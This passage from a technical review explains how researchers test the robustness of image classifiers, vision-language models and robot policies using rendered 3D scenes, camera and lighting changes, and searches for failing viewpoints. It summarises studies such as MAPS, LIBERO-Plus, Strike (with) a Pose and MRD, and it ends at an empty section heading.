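after rescaling the margin and every parameter to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A coefficient of −0.5 for distance means that when distance rises by one standard deviation, the margin falls by half of one. Because the parameters are nearly uncorrelated, each coefficient is approximately the correlation between that parameter and the margin. Angles that go full circle need special treatment, because 1° and 359° are almost the same direction but very different numbers. The regression uses the sine and cosine of each such angle and combines the two coefficients into one.

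A straight line can also miss an effect completely. If a model fails when the camera looks from far above or far below but succeeds in between, the best line through the results may be flat. The researchers therefore fitted a second regression that also includes the square of each term and the product of each pair. The products capture interactions, such as a dim lamp that matters only when the object is far away. Some of these terms are redundant (the squares of an angle's sine and cosine add up to 1), so ordinary regression has no unique solution. They used ridge regression, which gives a unique solution by penalizing large coefficients.

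### Camera distance and elevation

Galella and colleagues tested 20 classifiers on 100 of the 560 classes, which they chose to cover 20 groups of related objects. Camera distance had the largest average coefficient in the linear regression, and the margin fell as distance grew. Roll, elevation (the vertical angle) and background saturation also had considerable effects, while the lamp mattered less. In the second regression, elevation had a strong squared term, because margins dropped sharply when the camera was very high or very low. Distance and elevation were among the top three predictors for all 20 models, regardless of their ImageNet accuracy.

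Models with the same accuracy can respond differently to changes in a scene. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet have nearly the same accuracy as each other on both ImageNet (69.76% and 69.78%) and MAPS, but they differ markedly in their sensitivity to background saturation and lamp power. The researchers also rendered one strawberry 10,000 times, with 100 background hues and 100 camera angles, and the two models were confident for clearly different combinations of hue and angle. ImageNet scores would not help a developer choose between them for a dimly lit warehouse.

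The size of a coefficient depends on the range the tester chose. If the camera's distance ran from 1 to 2 units instead of 1 to 8, distance would probably explain much less of the variation in the margin, and another parameter might matter most. The result that distance matters most therefore applies to these nine ranges. Galella and colleagues say MAPS is not meant to measure robustness in actual use. They suspect that models fail at distances and elevations that are rare in ImageNet, but they did not count how often each occurs there.

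Some of the effect of distance is also unavoidable, as with the distant bullet train and chain. A tester needs to know which renders people can recognise to tell lost detail from a weakness of the model. The researchers looked at every mesh themselves, but they searched for recognisable views with three reference models that are also among the 20 models: AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The search succeeded for 98.6% of meshes with AlexNet and 99.5% with each of the other two.

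This check shows that each mesh has at least one good view, but it gives little information about the other renders. Every mesh in the experiment had passed it, yet none of the 20 models recognised a scarf in any of the 5,000 sampled views. A person might also fail to recognise the scarf in some of those views.

All 20 models are standard classifiers trained on ImageNet, and the newest designs date from about 2022. They can only choose from a fixed list of 1,000 labels. Most current systems for answering questions about images are vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, so their weaknesses may differ.

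### Vision-language models and new viewpoints

*4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapts a clinical test of spatial memory. The model receives a picture of a computer-generated landscape with four peaks, then four more pictures, and has to pick the one that shows the same place. In the four candidates, the camera has moved around the landscape by 0, 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees. Colours and textures change in every trial, even at 0 degrees, so the model can't simply match pixels.

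A model that ignores all differences does no better here than one that reacts to all of them, because it has to ignore the turn of the camera and still notice a different arrangement of peaks. Frey measures how different two arrangements are in metres. If p_ik is the position of landmark k in landscape i, R(φ) is a rotation by the angle φ, and K is the number of landmarks, the distance is

D(i, j) = min_φ (1/K) Σ_k ‖R(φ)p_ik − p_jk‖.

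In words, one landscape is rotated onto the other as closely as possible, and D is the average distance that remains between matching landmarks.

In the main test, the nearest wrong candidate was typically 6.8 metres from the right one by this measure. Each model answered 20 trials without a turn and 80 with one, and guessing would get 25% right. GPT-5.6 Luna got 100% right without a turn but 31% with one. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 65% and 39%, and a human got 100% and 82%. Larger models were better at recognising a place from the same side, but not after a turn. From the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to the 72-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 30% to 75% without a turn but fell from 29% to 20% with one.

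When Frey replaced the wrong candidates with landscapes about 31 metres away and kept everything else the same, Gemini's accuracy after a turn rose from 39% to 85%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 31% to 55%. Frey concludes that these models represent the layout, but only coarsely. Qwen2.5-VL didn't improve significantly. The comparison with people is weaker than the comparison between conditions because it rests on one person, and 20 trials are few for estimating accuracy without a turn.

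Frey's work also shows that controlling a scene doesn't make all of its properties independent. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy after a turn rose from 15% with one landmark to 75% with six. But landscapes with more landmarks also differ more from one another. The typical distance to the nearest wrong candidate was 0.9 metres with one landmark and 28.6 metres with six, so this experiment can't show whether the extra landmarks or the larger differences between landscapes made the task easier.

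A tester can also control a real scene and photograph it. In *Tri-Bench*, Bendkhale (2025) marked out 100 triangles inside a one-metre square of masking tape and photographed each straight on and at a tilt, with and without an everyday object nearby. Four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to describe the triangles' shapes and compare their sides and angles. The prompt mentioned the square, whose distorted outline contains enough information to correct for the tilt. Average accuracy was 71.0% on the straight-on photographs and 66.9% on the tilted ones. Over all the photographs, the answers matched the triangles as they appeared in the image (72.3%) slightly better than the real triangles (69.0%).

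The small drop overstates the models' robustness, because some of their answers barely depended on the image. When Bendkhale asked whether a triangle was equilateral, isosceles or scalene, the models almost always answered "scalene". They were right on 99.5% of scalene triangles, 1.4% of isosceles ones and none of the equilateral ones. Their accuracy on this question stayed near 64% whether or not the camera was tilted, because 64 of the 100 triangles were scalene.

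In *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), models see pictures of a robot doing a job, then judge from one more picture how far along the robot is. GPT-5's error was 14.6 when the last picture came from the same camera position as the others and 20.5 when it came from a different one. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's error rose from 16.8 to 30.9. Although its estimates were less exact from the new position, GPT-5 still put the stages in order equally well from both.

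### Robot policies when only the camera moves

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. If only the camera moves, the same movements will still complete the task, so the camera's position is a pure nuisance factor. If someone moves the object that the robot has to pick up, the policy has to produce different movements.

*AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo et al., 2026) tested two policies on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. LIBERO provides images from a fixed camera in front of the robot and another on its wrist, and the researchers moved only the front one. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 92.4% of attempts after small shifts, 72.2% after medium ones and 45.0% after large ones of up to 15 cm and 60 degrees. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 85.2% to 46.2%.

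They then added a network that takes images from the moved camera and estimates what the camera would have recorded from its old position. They left π0.5 itself unchanged, and its success rate after large shifts rose from 45.0% to 92.5%. Undoing the change of viewpoint removed most of the failures, which is strong evidence that the viewpoint caused them. The method requires someone to measure both camera positions.

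In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven factors: the camera, the robot's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background, image noise and the layout of the objects. They tested ten policies, which succeeded in 76.5% to 97.6% of the original LIBERO tasks. With a changed camera, six of the ten succeeded in fewer than 17% of tasks, and the best succeeded in 66.4%. The researchers moved the camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it in place by 2 to 10 degrees. They call their changes "modest", but a 75-degree swing gives a very different view.

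The wrist camera complicates these results because it keeps its normal view when the front camera moves. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of the tasks with a changed front camera, but a version without a wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the front camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of attempts. A policy can therefore get a fair score on the camera test while making little use of the changed view. To rule this out, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) hides the wrist view during training and testing, so its scores aren't comparable with ordinary LIBERO-Plus scores.

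Fei and colleagues also found policies that failed to respond when they should have. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene had little effect on several policies, but moving the target object greatly reduced their success, which suggests that they had learned where the target usually is. When the researchers changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often still performed the original task. Without this test, the policies' steady scores on reworded instructions would have suggested that they understood language.

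Changing one factor at a time can also miss failures. Suppose a policy succeeds in every ordinary attempt, in 80% with a moved camera and in 50% with different lighting. If the two effects are independent, it should succeed in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of attempts with both changes. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times on each pair of changes and found that it consistently did worse than this calculation predicts.

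Training on varied scenes helped much more with camera changes than with changes in starting pose. After Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes, its success rate with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. This fits Galella and colleagues' suspicion that models fail on views that are rare in their training data. Success with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

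### Newer policies on LIBERO-Plus

Researchers have since used LIBERO-Plus, whose final version has 10,030 tasks, to test newer policies. *PLaW-VLA* (2026), *ΔWAM* (2026) and *Leap-VLA* (2026) each present the policy they are named after, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports results for the policy ABot-M0. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | All seven factors | Camera | Lighting | Background |
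|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6 | 56.4 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT version trained on varied scenes | 79.5 | 92.8 | 94.9 | 93.9 |
| PLaW-VLA | 72.7 | 41.5 | 93.1 | 93.6 |
| ABot-M0 | 80.0 | 65.7 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| ΔWAM | 87.8 | 60.9 | 86.8 | 94.1 |
| Leap-VLA | 69.2 | 77.2 | 53.5 | 55.6 |

A policy with a good overall score can still be weak on camera changes. ΔWAM has the highest overall score in the table but is almost 15 points behind its best competitor on camera changes, and it succeeds in only 58.4% of tasks with a changed layout. Designing a policy to accept different numbers of cameras doesn't solve the problem. The policy in *X-World* (2026) does this, but it scored 3.8 points lower on camera changes than the policy its developers compared it with.

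Leap-VLA, by contrast, handles camera changes better than most of the other policies but has trouble with lighting and backgrounds, which its developers attribute to overfitting to the colours and brightness of the training images. So camera changes aren't the hardest factor for every policy. The factors that matter were much more similar across the 20 classifiers in MAPS, perhaps because all 20 were trained on the same photographs.

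Comparisons between the columns need care because, as *RoboSeed* warns, the categories differ in difficulty. There is also no common unit for comparing the size of a change of lamp with that of a 30-degree swing of the camera. LIBERO-Plus grades its tasks into five levels of difficulty, but Fei and colleagues set the levels by how often four existing policies succeeded, so a level doesn't correspond to a fixed number of degrees or centimetres. Comparing two policies within one column avoids this problem, because both face the same changes.

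## Searching a 3D scene for views that fail

Random renders give a good estimate of a model's average error, but they can miss rare failures. If a model fails in one scene out of 100,000, a test of 5,000 random renders has only about a 5% chance of including a failure. A tester who cares about the worst-case error can instead use the model's answer to each render to choose the next scene to render.

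Suppose the tester varies only an object's pose, which takes six numbers: three for its rotation and three for its position. Call this list of numbers w. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, state the search as

w* = argmax_w f_t(R(w)),

where R(w) is the rendered image of the object in pose w, and f_t is the probability that a classifier gives to a chosen wrong label t. If the object is a mug and t is "bowl", w* is the pose in which the classifier is most confident that the mug is a bowl. The standard search for adversarial examples has the same form, but it runs over images within a fixed pixel distance of the original. A tester who doesn't mind which wrong label comes out can look for the pose in which the correct label has the lowest probability.

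### Random search, finite differences and gradients

The simplest method is to try random poses and keep the best one. It works with any renderer and any model, but it doesn't use the results of earlier tries.

The method of finite differences estimates which way to move. Let L be a loss that falls as the probability of t rises. The tester nudges one parameter w_i slightly up and slightly down, renders both scenes, and computes the slope

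[L(w_i + h/2) − L(w_i − h/2)] / h.

After doing this for every parameter, the tester moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers L, and repeats. Alcorn and colleagues used h = 0.001 and described each of the three angles by its sine and cosine, which makes nine parameters and 18 renders per step. That is manageable for a pose, but reshaping a mesh with 10,000 corner points involves 30,000 coordinates, so a single step takes 60,000 renders.

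A differentiable renderer avoids this cost by supplying all the slopes together. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂x · ∂x/∂w.

The first factor is how the loss changes with each pixel, which researchers already compute for ordinary adversarial examples. The second is how each pixel changes with each scene parameter, which comes from the renderer.

Alcorn and colleagues compared the three methods on 30 objects. For each object, they targeted the 50 wrong labels that random search had produced most often. They started every run from a promising random pose and allowed 100 steps. The median success rate was 78% for random search, 92% for finite differences and 32% for gradients from a differentiable renderer.

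Finite differences had an advantage here, because each step used 18 renders while a step of random search used one. The 32% also can't be compared directly with the other two figures, because it comes from a different renderer with slightly different lighting and distances. But the researchers did find the gradients from that renderer surprisingly noisy.

### Why edges and shadows cause trouble

Suppose a white mug with brightness 0.9 is in front of a dark table with brightness 0.1, and one pixel lies just beside the mug's edge. A basic renderer colours the pixel according to which object lies at its centre. As the mug slides towards the pixel, the pixel's brightness stays at 0.1 until the mug's edge reaches the centre, then jumps to 0.9. The slope of brightness against the mug's position is 0 on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump, so it gives a search that relies on it no indication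 that sliding the mug changes the pixel.

A better renderer averages the colour at many random points within the pixel. If the mug covers a share s of the pixel, the brightness is 0.1 + 0.8s, which changes smoothly as the mug moves. But each point still shows either mug or table, so software that differentiates the colour at each point and averages the results gets 0, although the true slope is 0.8 per pixel width.

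Shadows cause the same problem, because a point on the table either has a clear line to the lamp or doesn't. Beilharz and Wallis (2025), in *MRD*, describe the full derivative of a pixel as the sum of an interior term and a boundary term. The interior term covers smooth changes in shading and material, and the boundary term covers anything that comes into or goes out of view. In the mug example, the interior term is 0 and the boundary term is 0.8. The boundary term dominates near outlines and shadow edges.

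Renderers handle the boundary term in different ways. The one that Alcorn and colleagues used replaces the jump with a gradual change, which gives usable but approximate slopes. Liu and colleagues leave the term out, which is reasonable for tiny changes of shape but means their method can't turn an object to show its other side. Mitsuba 3, the renderer in *MRD*, can take extra samples near the edges to estimate the term properly.

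*UNDREAM* (2025) notes that differentiable renderers lack features such as complex weather, so researchers who want realistic scenes often use game engines and do without gradients. Testers can instead search in a differentiable renderer and test the results in a more realistic one. In *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments*, Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021) computed misleading surface textures in a simple differentiable renderer, then put the objects into the more realistic Unity game engine, where the textures still fooled classifiers to some extent.

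### Strange poses of familiar objects

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the best 30: 20 vehicles and 10 other items relevant to traffic scenes, such as a traffic light and a park bench. They first checked that Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, could recognise the renders by turning each object in 30-degree steps at three distances, which gave 36 ordinary views per object. Inception-v3 was right on 83.23% of these views, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs. The figure for renders is slightly inflated because the researchers had picked objects that the classifier recognised well, but it shows that poor rendering can't explain most of the later failures.

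They then drew poses at random, allowing any rotation and a wide range of distances but keeping the object's centre inside the frame. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right in only 3.09% of poses. Accuracy was low under bright, medium and dark lighting. The correct answers came mostly from close range and a few orientations, while confident mistakes were spread over the whole range of poses. Inception-v3 was usually less confident when it was wrong, typically giving its answer a probability of 0.21, compared with 0.41 when it was right.

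Small changes could also cause mistakes. For each object, the researchers took 100 poses in which Inception-v3 had recognised it and changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values. The smallest change that caused a mistake was typically 10.31 degrees for yaw (turning left or right), 8.02 degrees for pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and 9.17 degrees for roll (tilting sideways). However, the starting poses came from the random sample, so many may already have been unusual. Inception-v3 would probably still recognise a bus after a larger turn from a normal angle, since it recognised most objects from most of the 12 directions in the ordinary views.

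The researchers also gave other networks 1,350 poses per object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9. AlexNet got a median of 99.9% of them wrong, and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong. AlexNet also got 99.67% of ordinary random poses wrong, so its error rate here is little evidence that it shares Inception-v3's weaknesses. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in only 10.1% of cases, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%.

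YOLOv3, a network that locates and labels objects, tended to fail on the same poses as Inception-v3, even though the two networks had different training images and different tasks. On 13 objects that YOLOv3 recognised well in ordinary views, it was right on 81.03% of the random poses that Inception-v3 had confidently got right, and on 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had got wrong.

Adding failing poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training data helped mainly with those objects. Its error on random poses fell from 99.67% to 6.7% for the 30, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% for seven new objects.

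All these networks date from 2012 to 2018, so the figures are not a guide to current models, but the method is still in use. *LychSim* (2026), a simulator for vision research, includes "adversarial examiners", programs that search the simulator's parameters for a model's weaknesses. These programs found failures even with common objects in simple scenes.

### Why 97% is not an error rate relative to people

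Inception-v3 classified a median of 3.09% of random poses correctly, but people might also have struggled with some of the poses it got wrong. The random poses include vehicles seen from directly underneath, objects far from the camera, and objects cut off by the edge of the frame. Alcorn and colleagues show failures on objects that people can easily recognise, such as a school bus on its side, but they report no human score on the full random sample. They also call the task of naming an object in an arbitrary pose "ill-posed".

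A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose people can recognise a share q of the poses, and all of the classifier's correct answers fall within that share. Its error on the recognisable poses is then

1 − 0.0309/q.

The error is about 94% if q is 50%, and about 69% if q is 10%. Both would be poor results for a classifier that gets 83% of ordinary views right, but the experiment doesn't show which is closer to the true error. Finding out requires tests of how well people recognise objects in odd poses.

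The figure also depends on how the researchers chose random poses. They drew yaw, pitch and roll evenly from 0 to 360 degrees, which produces more steep angles than an even spread over all orientations would. If steep poses are harder to recognise, the same classifier would score higher on an even spread.

None of this makes the individual failures less valid. If people can see that a render shows a school bus but the classifier labels it "snowplough", the classifier is wrong, however the tester found the pose. Searching is a good way to find such cases, but it provides little evidence of how common they are.

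### Changing light, material and shape

*Strike (with) a Pose* sets no limit on how far the object can move. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* instead tests whether changes to a scene can fool a network while hardly changing the image. The researchers used a differentiable renderer to vary the lighting, the material, and the surface normals (the direction each part of a surface faces). They capped any change in brightness at 18 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They attacked two classifiers on 233 images of rendered objects. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

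| What the attack changed | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Surface normals | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 14.2 |
| Material | 18.9 | 3.4 |
| Normals, lighting and material together | 94.4 | 94.9 |

Attacks on surface normals probably worked so well because they are almost pixel attacks. The renderer stores one normal for every pixel, so a search can adjust each pixel's shading nearly independently. Changing a lamp or material affects many pixels together, so the search has much less freedom. Meloni and colleagues also point out that the researchers kept the view fixed, and that the altered surface might look wrong from other viewpoints.

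The researchers used Blender and finite differences to vary 14 numbers that set the object's colour, position and rotation and the lighting, again penalising visible changes. These scene changes fooled AlexNet on 14 of 102 images and ResNet-34 on 6, while pixel attacks fooled them on 99 and 102. The low rates for scene changes don't show that the networks would cope with large movements, because the penalty on pixel changes discouraged such movements.

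The researchers also tried to reproduce successful pixel attacks by adjusting the scene. AlexNet still gave the wrong label in only 8 cases, and in most of the others it gave the original label again. The search may have missed some solutions, but the result supports the objection that many pixel attacks don't correspond to any plausible change in the light or the object.

Liu and colleagues also varied lighting and shape, but they limited how much the scene could change rather than how much the image could. They described the lighting with 49 numbers for each of three colours, in a form that favours the broad, soft variations of natural light. By adjusting these numbers, they got ResNet-101 to label a T-shirt as a miniskirt. They changed shapes by moving the corner points of meshes, each of which had more than 10,000 such points. One jaguar was labelled as a cat when seen from one side and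 as a dog from the other.

Searched changes fooled the classifier more often than random changes of the same maximum size. Searching was harder when the researchers restricted the lighting to realistic skies, which their model described with only three numbers. This fits the pattern in the table, where attacks with fewer numbers to adjust did worse under the same limit on visible change.

Many of these failures carried over to other networks. Lighting that fooled a ResNet also fooled AlexNet 81.2% of the time and DenseNet 43.5%. For altered shapes, the rates were 70.3% and 40.1%.

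Failures caused by lighting carried over to other viewpoints far more often than failures caused by altered shapes. Liu and colleagues sampled 500 views that the classifier had got right, searched for a failure using some of them, and tested the result on all 500. Lighting found using one view fooled the classifier on 29.4% of the views, and lighting found using five views fooled it on 64.2%. For altered shapes, the figures were 0.6% and 3.6%. A robot that moved its head slightly would therefore recover from most of the shape failures, but not from many of the lighting failures. A likely reason, according to Alcorn and colleagues, is that Liu and colleagues changed the shapes so little that the effect resembled a change to the surface pattern.

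Lighting searches can also produce useful training data. When Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier in the ordinary way, it recognised 4.6% of 500 photographs of oranges under unusual projected light. Adding 100 renders with random lighting to the training images raised this to 40.4%, and adding 100 renders with lighting chosen by search raised it to 65.8%. The test covered only one kind of object in one laboratory.

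### Failures among familiar views

Networks may fail on odd poses because they rarely see such poses in training. Galella and colleagues suspect this explains the failures in MAPS. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) designed an experiment that ruled out this cause. They trained networks on about half a million rendered images of objects from 11 categories, drawing every camera and lamp setting from fixed ranges, and tested them only on settings from the same ranges. All objects had the same plain material and background, so the networks could not use either to identify the category.

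Their method, CMA-Search, starts from an image the network gets right. It tries a cluster of nearby camera settings, keeps those that bring the network closest to a mistake, and centres the next cluster on them. It also stretches the cluster in directions that have worked. The search needs no gradients, so it avoids the problem with edges.

CMA-Search found a mistake for 71% of the images that a ResNet18 labelled correctly, moving the camera by an average of only 1.83% of its range. When it changed the lighting instead, it found a mistake for 42% of images, with an average change of 6.52%. The mistakes did not cluster in any obvious part of the range, such as upside-down views.

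The success rates correlate closely with ordinary accuracy, though. The table gives each network's accuracy on random test images and the percentage of correctly labelled images from which the camera search found a mistake.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Camera search succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82 | 45 |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80 | 53 |
| ResNet18, trained on ImageNet first | 76 | 58 |
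| ResNet18 | 75 | 71 |
| DeiT, distilled | 64 | 86 |
| DeiT | 63 | 85 |
| ViT | 58 | 85 |

A network that gets a quarter of random images wrong has many mistakes for a search to find, and some are bound to be close to images it gets right. The results show that a network can fail on familiar views, but not that a much more accurate network would fail as easily.

In a simpler experiment from the same paper, Madan and colleagues drew points from two classes, one with every coordinate between −10 and 10 and the other with every coordinate between 20 and 40. They trained small networks until they were more than 99% accurate. Unless the training set was very large, CMA-Search could still start from nearly any correctly labelled point and find a mistake without leaving that class's range. Going from 20 coordinates to 100 raised the number of training points needed for robustness almost a hundredfold.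 With 500 coordinates, even 10 million points were not enough. At least on artificial data, then, a network can have high average accuracy even when a search from almost any point can find a mistake.

Madan and colleagues conclude that mistakes lie close to the true boundary between classes, where training examples are rare because the space is so large. Their plots for the artificial data support this. The explanation is less certain for the rendered objects, which they couldn't plot in the same way because nobody knows exactly where the boundary between two kinds of object lies.

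### Searching from photographs

All of these searches need a 3D model of the object, usually made by an artist. ViewFool, a later method, instead takes photographs of an object from many sides and fits a neural radiance field (NeRF) to them, a network that stores the colour and density at each point in space. The tester can then render the object from new camera positions without a mesh.

As *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes it, ViewFool searches for a distribution of bad viewpoints, and an entropy term keeps the distribution spread out. In the notation used so far, with v for the viewpoint and p for the distribution, it maximises

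E_{v∼p} [ ℓ( f(g(v)), y ) ] + λ · H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy, which grows as p becomes more spread out, and λ sets how much this counts. Without the entropy term, p could shrink to a single viewpoint that a real camera would almost never hit exactly. A wide region of bad viewpoints is a more serious problem for the model's users, and easier to reproduce. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* criticises ViewFool for not finding diverse enough viewpoints, and develops a faster method whose results can serve as training data.

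*AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor for vision-language models that needs only one photograph. The method varies six numbers: three rotation angles, a horizontal and a vertical shift, and a change of size. The software cuts the object out of the photograph, fills in the background behind it, and estimates the object's 3D shape. It then renders the object in a new pose and blends it back into the picture. Gradients don't pass reliably through this chain, so the researchers search with the same kind of evolving cluster as CMA-Search.

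The search could easily make a model fail by distorting the object until nobody could recognise it. To discourage this, Ruan and colleagues trained a separate network on 120,000 examples to score how natural a picture looks, and made the search favour high scores. GPT-4o produced the initial scores for those examples, and volunteers checked them.

On the resulting pictures, recognition performance dropped by 65% to 80% for OpenCLIP and BLIP-2, and GPT-4o's performance at describing pictures and answering questions about them dropped by nearly 50%. The researchers had searched for pictures that a simpler image-and-text matching model would misjudge and did not run the search on GPT-4o, so the failures carried over between quite different models.

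It is harder to tell how much of the drop comes from the new pose than it would be with a mesh, because the software has to invent the hidden side of the object. If it makes a mistake there, the new image changes the object as well as the viewpoint. The naturalness score reduces this problem, but a picture can look natural and still show a different object. Other searches that use learned generators share this weakness. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't show how current models would do.

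### Different scenes with matching activations

A search can also run in reverse. Instead of looking for a harmless change that alters a network's answer, Beilharz and Wallis look for a physically different scene that leaves the network's activations the same. Activations are the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. In colour science, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same to people, so Beilharz and Wallis call their scenes model metamers. If a(x) stands for the activations that an image x produces, they look for a scene z′, different from z, with

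a(g(z′)) ≈ a(g(z)).

This is a way to look for excessive invariance. If a network produces the same activations for a dragon and a lump, nothing computed from those activations can tell the two apart. The problem differs from the bas-relief ambiguity, in which the images themselves are identical, so no network could distinguish the objects.

Their method, MRD (short for "metamers rendered differentiably"), works as follows when the target is a shape:

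1. Render the target, such as a dragon, from up to 25 directions, and record the network's activations for each image.
2. Replace the dragon with a sphere made of 16,000 movable points, keeping the lighting and material the same.
3. Render the new object from one of the directions and measure how far its activations are from the dragon's.
4. Pass the gradient back through the network and the renderer to the points, and move them slightly.
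5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 over all directions, for up to 500 rounds, adding points when the object needs more detail.

The network itself never changes. For materials, the shape stays fixed and the search adjusts properties such as roughness and colour.

Beilharz and Wallis tested six networks. ResNet-50 and VGG are standard image classifiers, and ResNet-50-SIN is a ResNet trained on images with altered textures so that it relies more on shape. LPIPS uses VGG's activations to predict how similar two images look to people. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and CLIP learned to match images with text.

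Activations never match perfectly, so the researchers needed a threshold. For each scene, they first ran the search comparing pixels instead of activations. This recovered the target well, and they recorded how similar the resulting activations were to the target's. A scene counts as a metamer if its activations are at least that similar.

The materials results table in the first version of the paper, from December 2025, lists 24 combinations of four materials and six networks. Of these, 20 reached the threshold, although the text gives 21. ResNet-50 accounted for three of the four misses, each by 0.003 or less on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For shapes, 15 searches reached the threshold and 56 did not. LPIPS and VGG succeeded most often.

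A search can reach the threshold either because the network's activations capture the shape or because they leave out much of it. With LPIPS, the search turned the sphere into a dragon that looked the same as the one from the pixel search, which suggests that LPIPS activations contain enough information to recover the shape. With ResNet-50, the search produced a spiky blob that looks nothing like a dragon to people, yet its activations came close to the dragon's. This suggests that ResNet-50's activations leave out much of what makes a shape a dragon. Only the LPIPS result counts as a metamer, because the blob narrowly missed the threshold. The number of metamers is therefore a poor measure of how well a network represents shape, and someone has to look at the results.

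The threshold also differs between networks. A translucent material with a similarity of 0.706 counted as a metamer for CLIP because the pixel search had reached only 0.653. For ResNet-50-SIN, the threshold was 0.998. To check that high similarity is unusual, Beilharz and Wallis compared one dragon with 1,000 unrelated objects. In the example they show, which is for LPIPS, the unrelated objects scored clearly lower. The same comparison for ResNet-50 would help show how surprising the blob is, since many unrelated shapes might also score high on that network.

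A failed search is also hard to interpret, because the network may be sensitive to the difference between the two shapes or the search may have got stuck. Getting stuck is a real possibility with shapes, which have thousands of adjustable coordinates and depend heavily on the difficult gradients at edges. Stuck searches may explain part of the gap between the results for shapes and materials.

Beilharz and Wallis describe *MRD* as a proof of principle and list several other limits. The background stayed visible during the search, so the object's outline may have been a strong clue. Many views were from below, an angle that is rare in ImageNet. The networks may respond differently to renders than to photographs. The researchers also relied on their own judgement of how similar the shapes were. Asking people to name the blobs, without telling them the target, would measure the resemblance.

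## Whether results on rendered images hold for real objects

A developer who sees a classifier fail on a rendered mug usually wants to know whether it would also fail on a real one. The difference between renders and real inputs, called the reality gap, can make a test too easy or too hard. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) rendered objects in simple poses on a white background. ResNet-18 recognised the rendered lemon every time, compared with 76% of ImageNet's photographs of lemons. It recognised the rendered mug only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42% of ImageNet's mugs.

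### Where renders and photographs differ

Materials are one source of the gap. Photogrammetry, which builds a 3D model of an object from photographs, tends to store reflections as part of the object's colour. If someone scans a steel hammer under a ceiling lamp, the bright spot becomes a pale patch that stays in place when the model turns, whereas on a real hammer it would move. Leclerc and colleagues adjusted the reflectance and roughness of their 3D models by hand to reduce such errors.

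Renders also tend to leave out things that normally accompany an object. The MAPS software doesn't yet let testers add other objects or partly hide the main one. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that ResNet-18 did worse on their mug when its inside was visible, and suspected this was because mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee. They rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. ResNet-18 gave the same answer for every mixture from only 20.7% of the viewpoints, and it was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. Its mistakes on empty mugs still count, but a test with only empty mugs could underestimate how well it recognizes mugs in a café.

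Clean backgrounds can have the opposite effect, making objects easier to recognize. When Leclerc and colleagues put the same mug in 408 different surroundings, ResNet-18 did best with skies, fields and mountains, and worst with indoor and city scenes, where mugs are more common. The backgrounds it did well on were mostly free of clutter, and it made more mistakes on backgrounds with more edges.

The choice of objects also limits how far results from MAPS apply to real objects. MAPS lacks mammals, and more generally it is less likely to include specific classes than general ones. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges meanings from general to specific. Galella and colleagues found that each step towards a more specific class lowered the odds of inclusion in MAPS by about 24%, and leaving out dogs hardly changed this. They attribute the pattern partly to which 3D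 models are available. Because of this pattern, a result from MAPS is better evidence about guitars than about particular species of bird.

### A realistic look is not enough

Whether a render looks real, whether a person can name the object in it, and whether a real object would cause the same failure are separate questions. In *Rendering Synthetic Objects into Legacy Photographs* (2019), people saw a real photograph next to one with rendered objects inserted and picked the one they thought was real. They were wrong 34% of the time, compared with 17% for a simpler rendering method. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

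Even 50% wouldn't show that a network responds to the two pictures in the same way, since adversarial examples show that networks can react strongly to differences people can't see. A render can also look artificial and still be good enough to test with. Nobody would mistake a mug floating in front of a grey background for a real scene, but a classifier may recognise the mug as easily as one in a photograph.

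### People and networks on unusual poses

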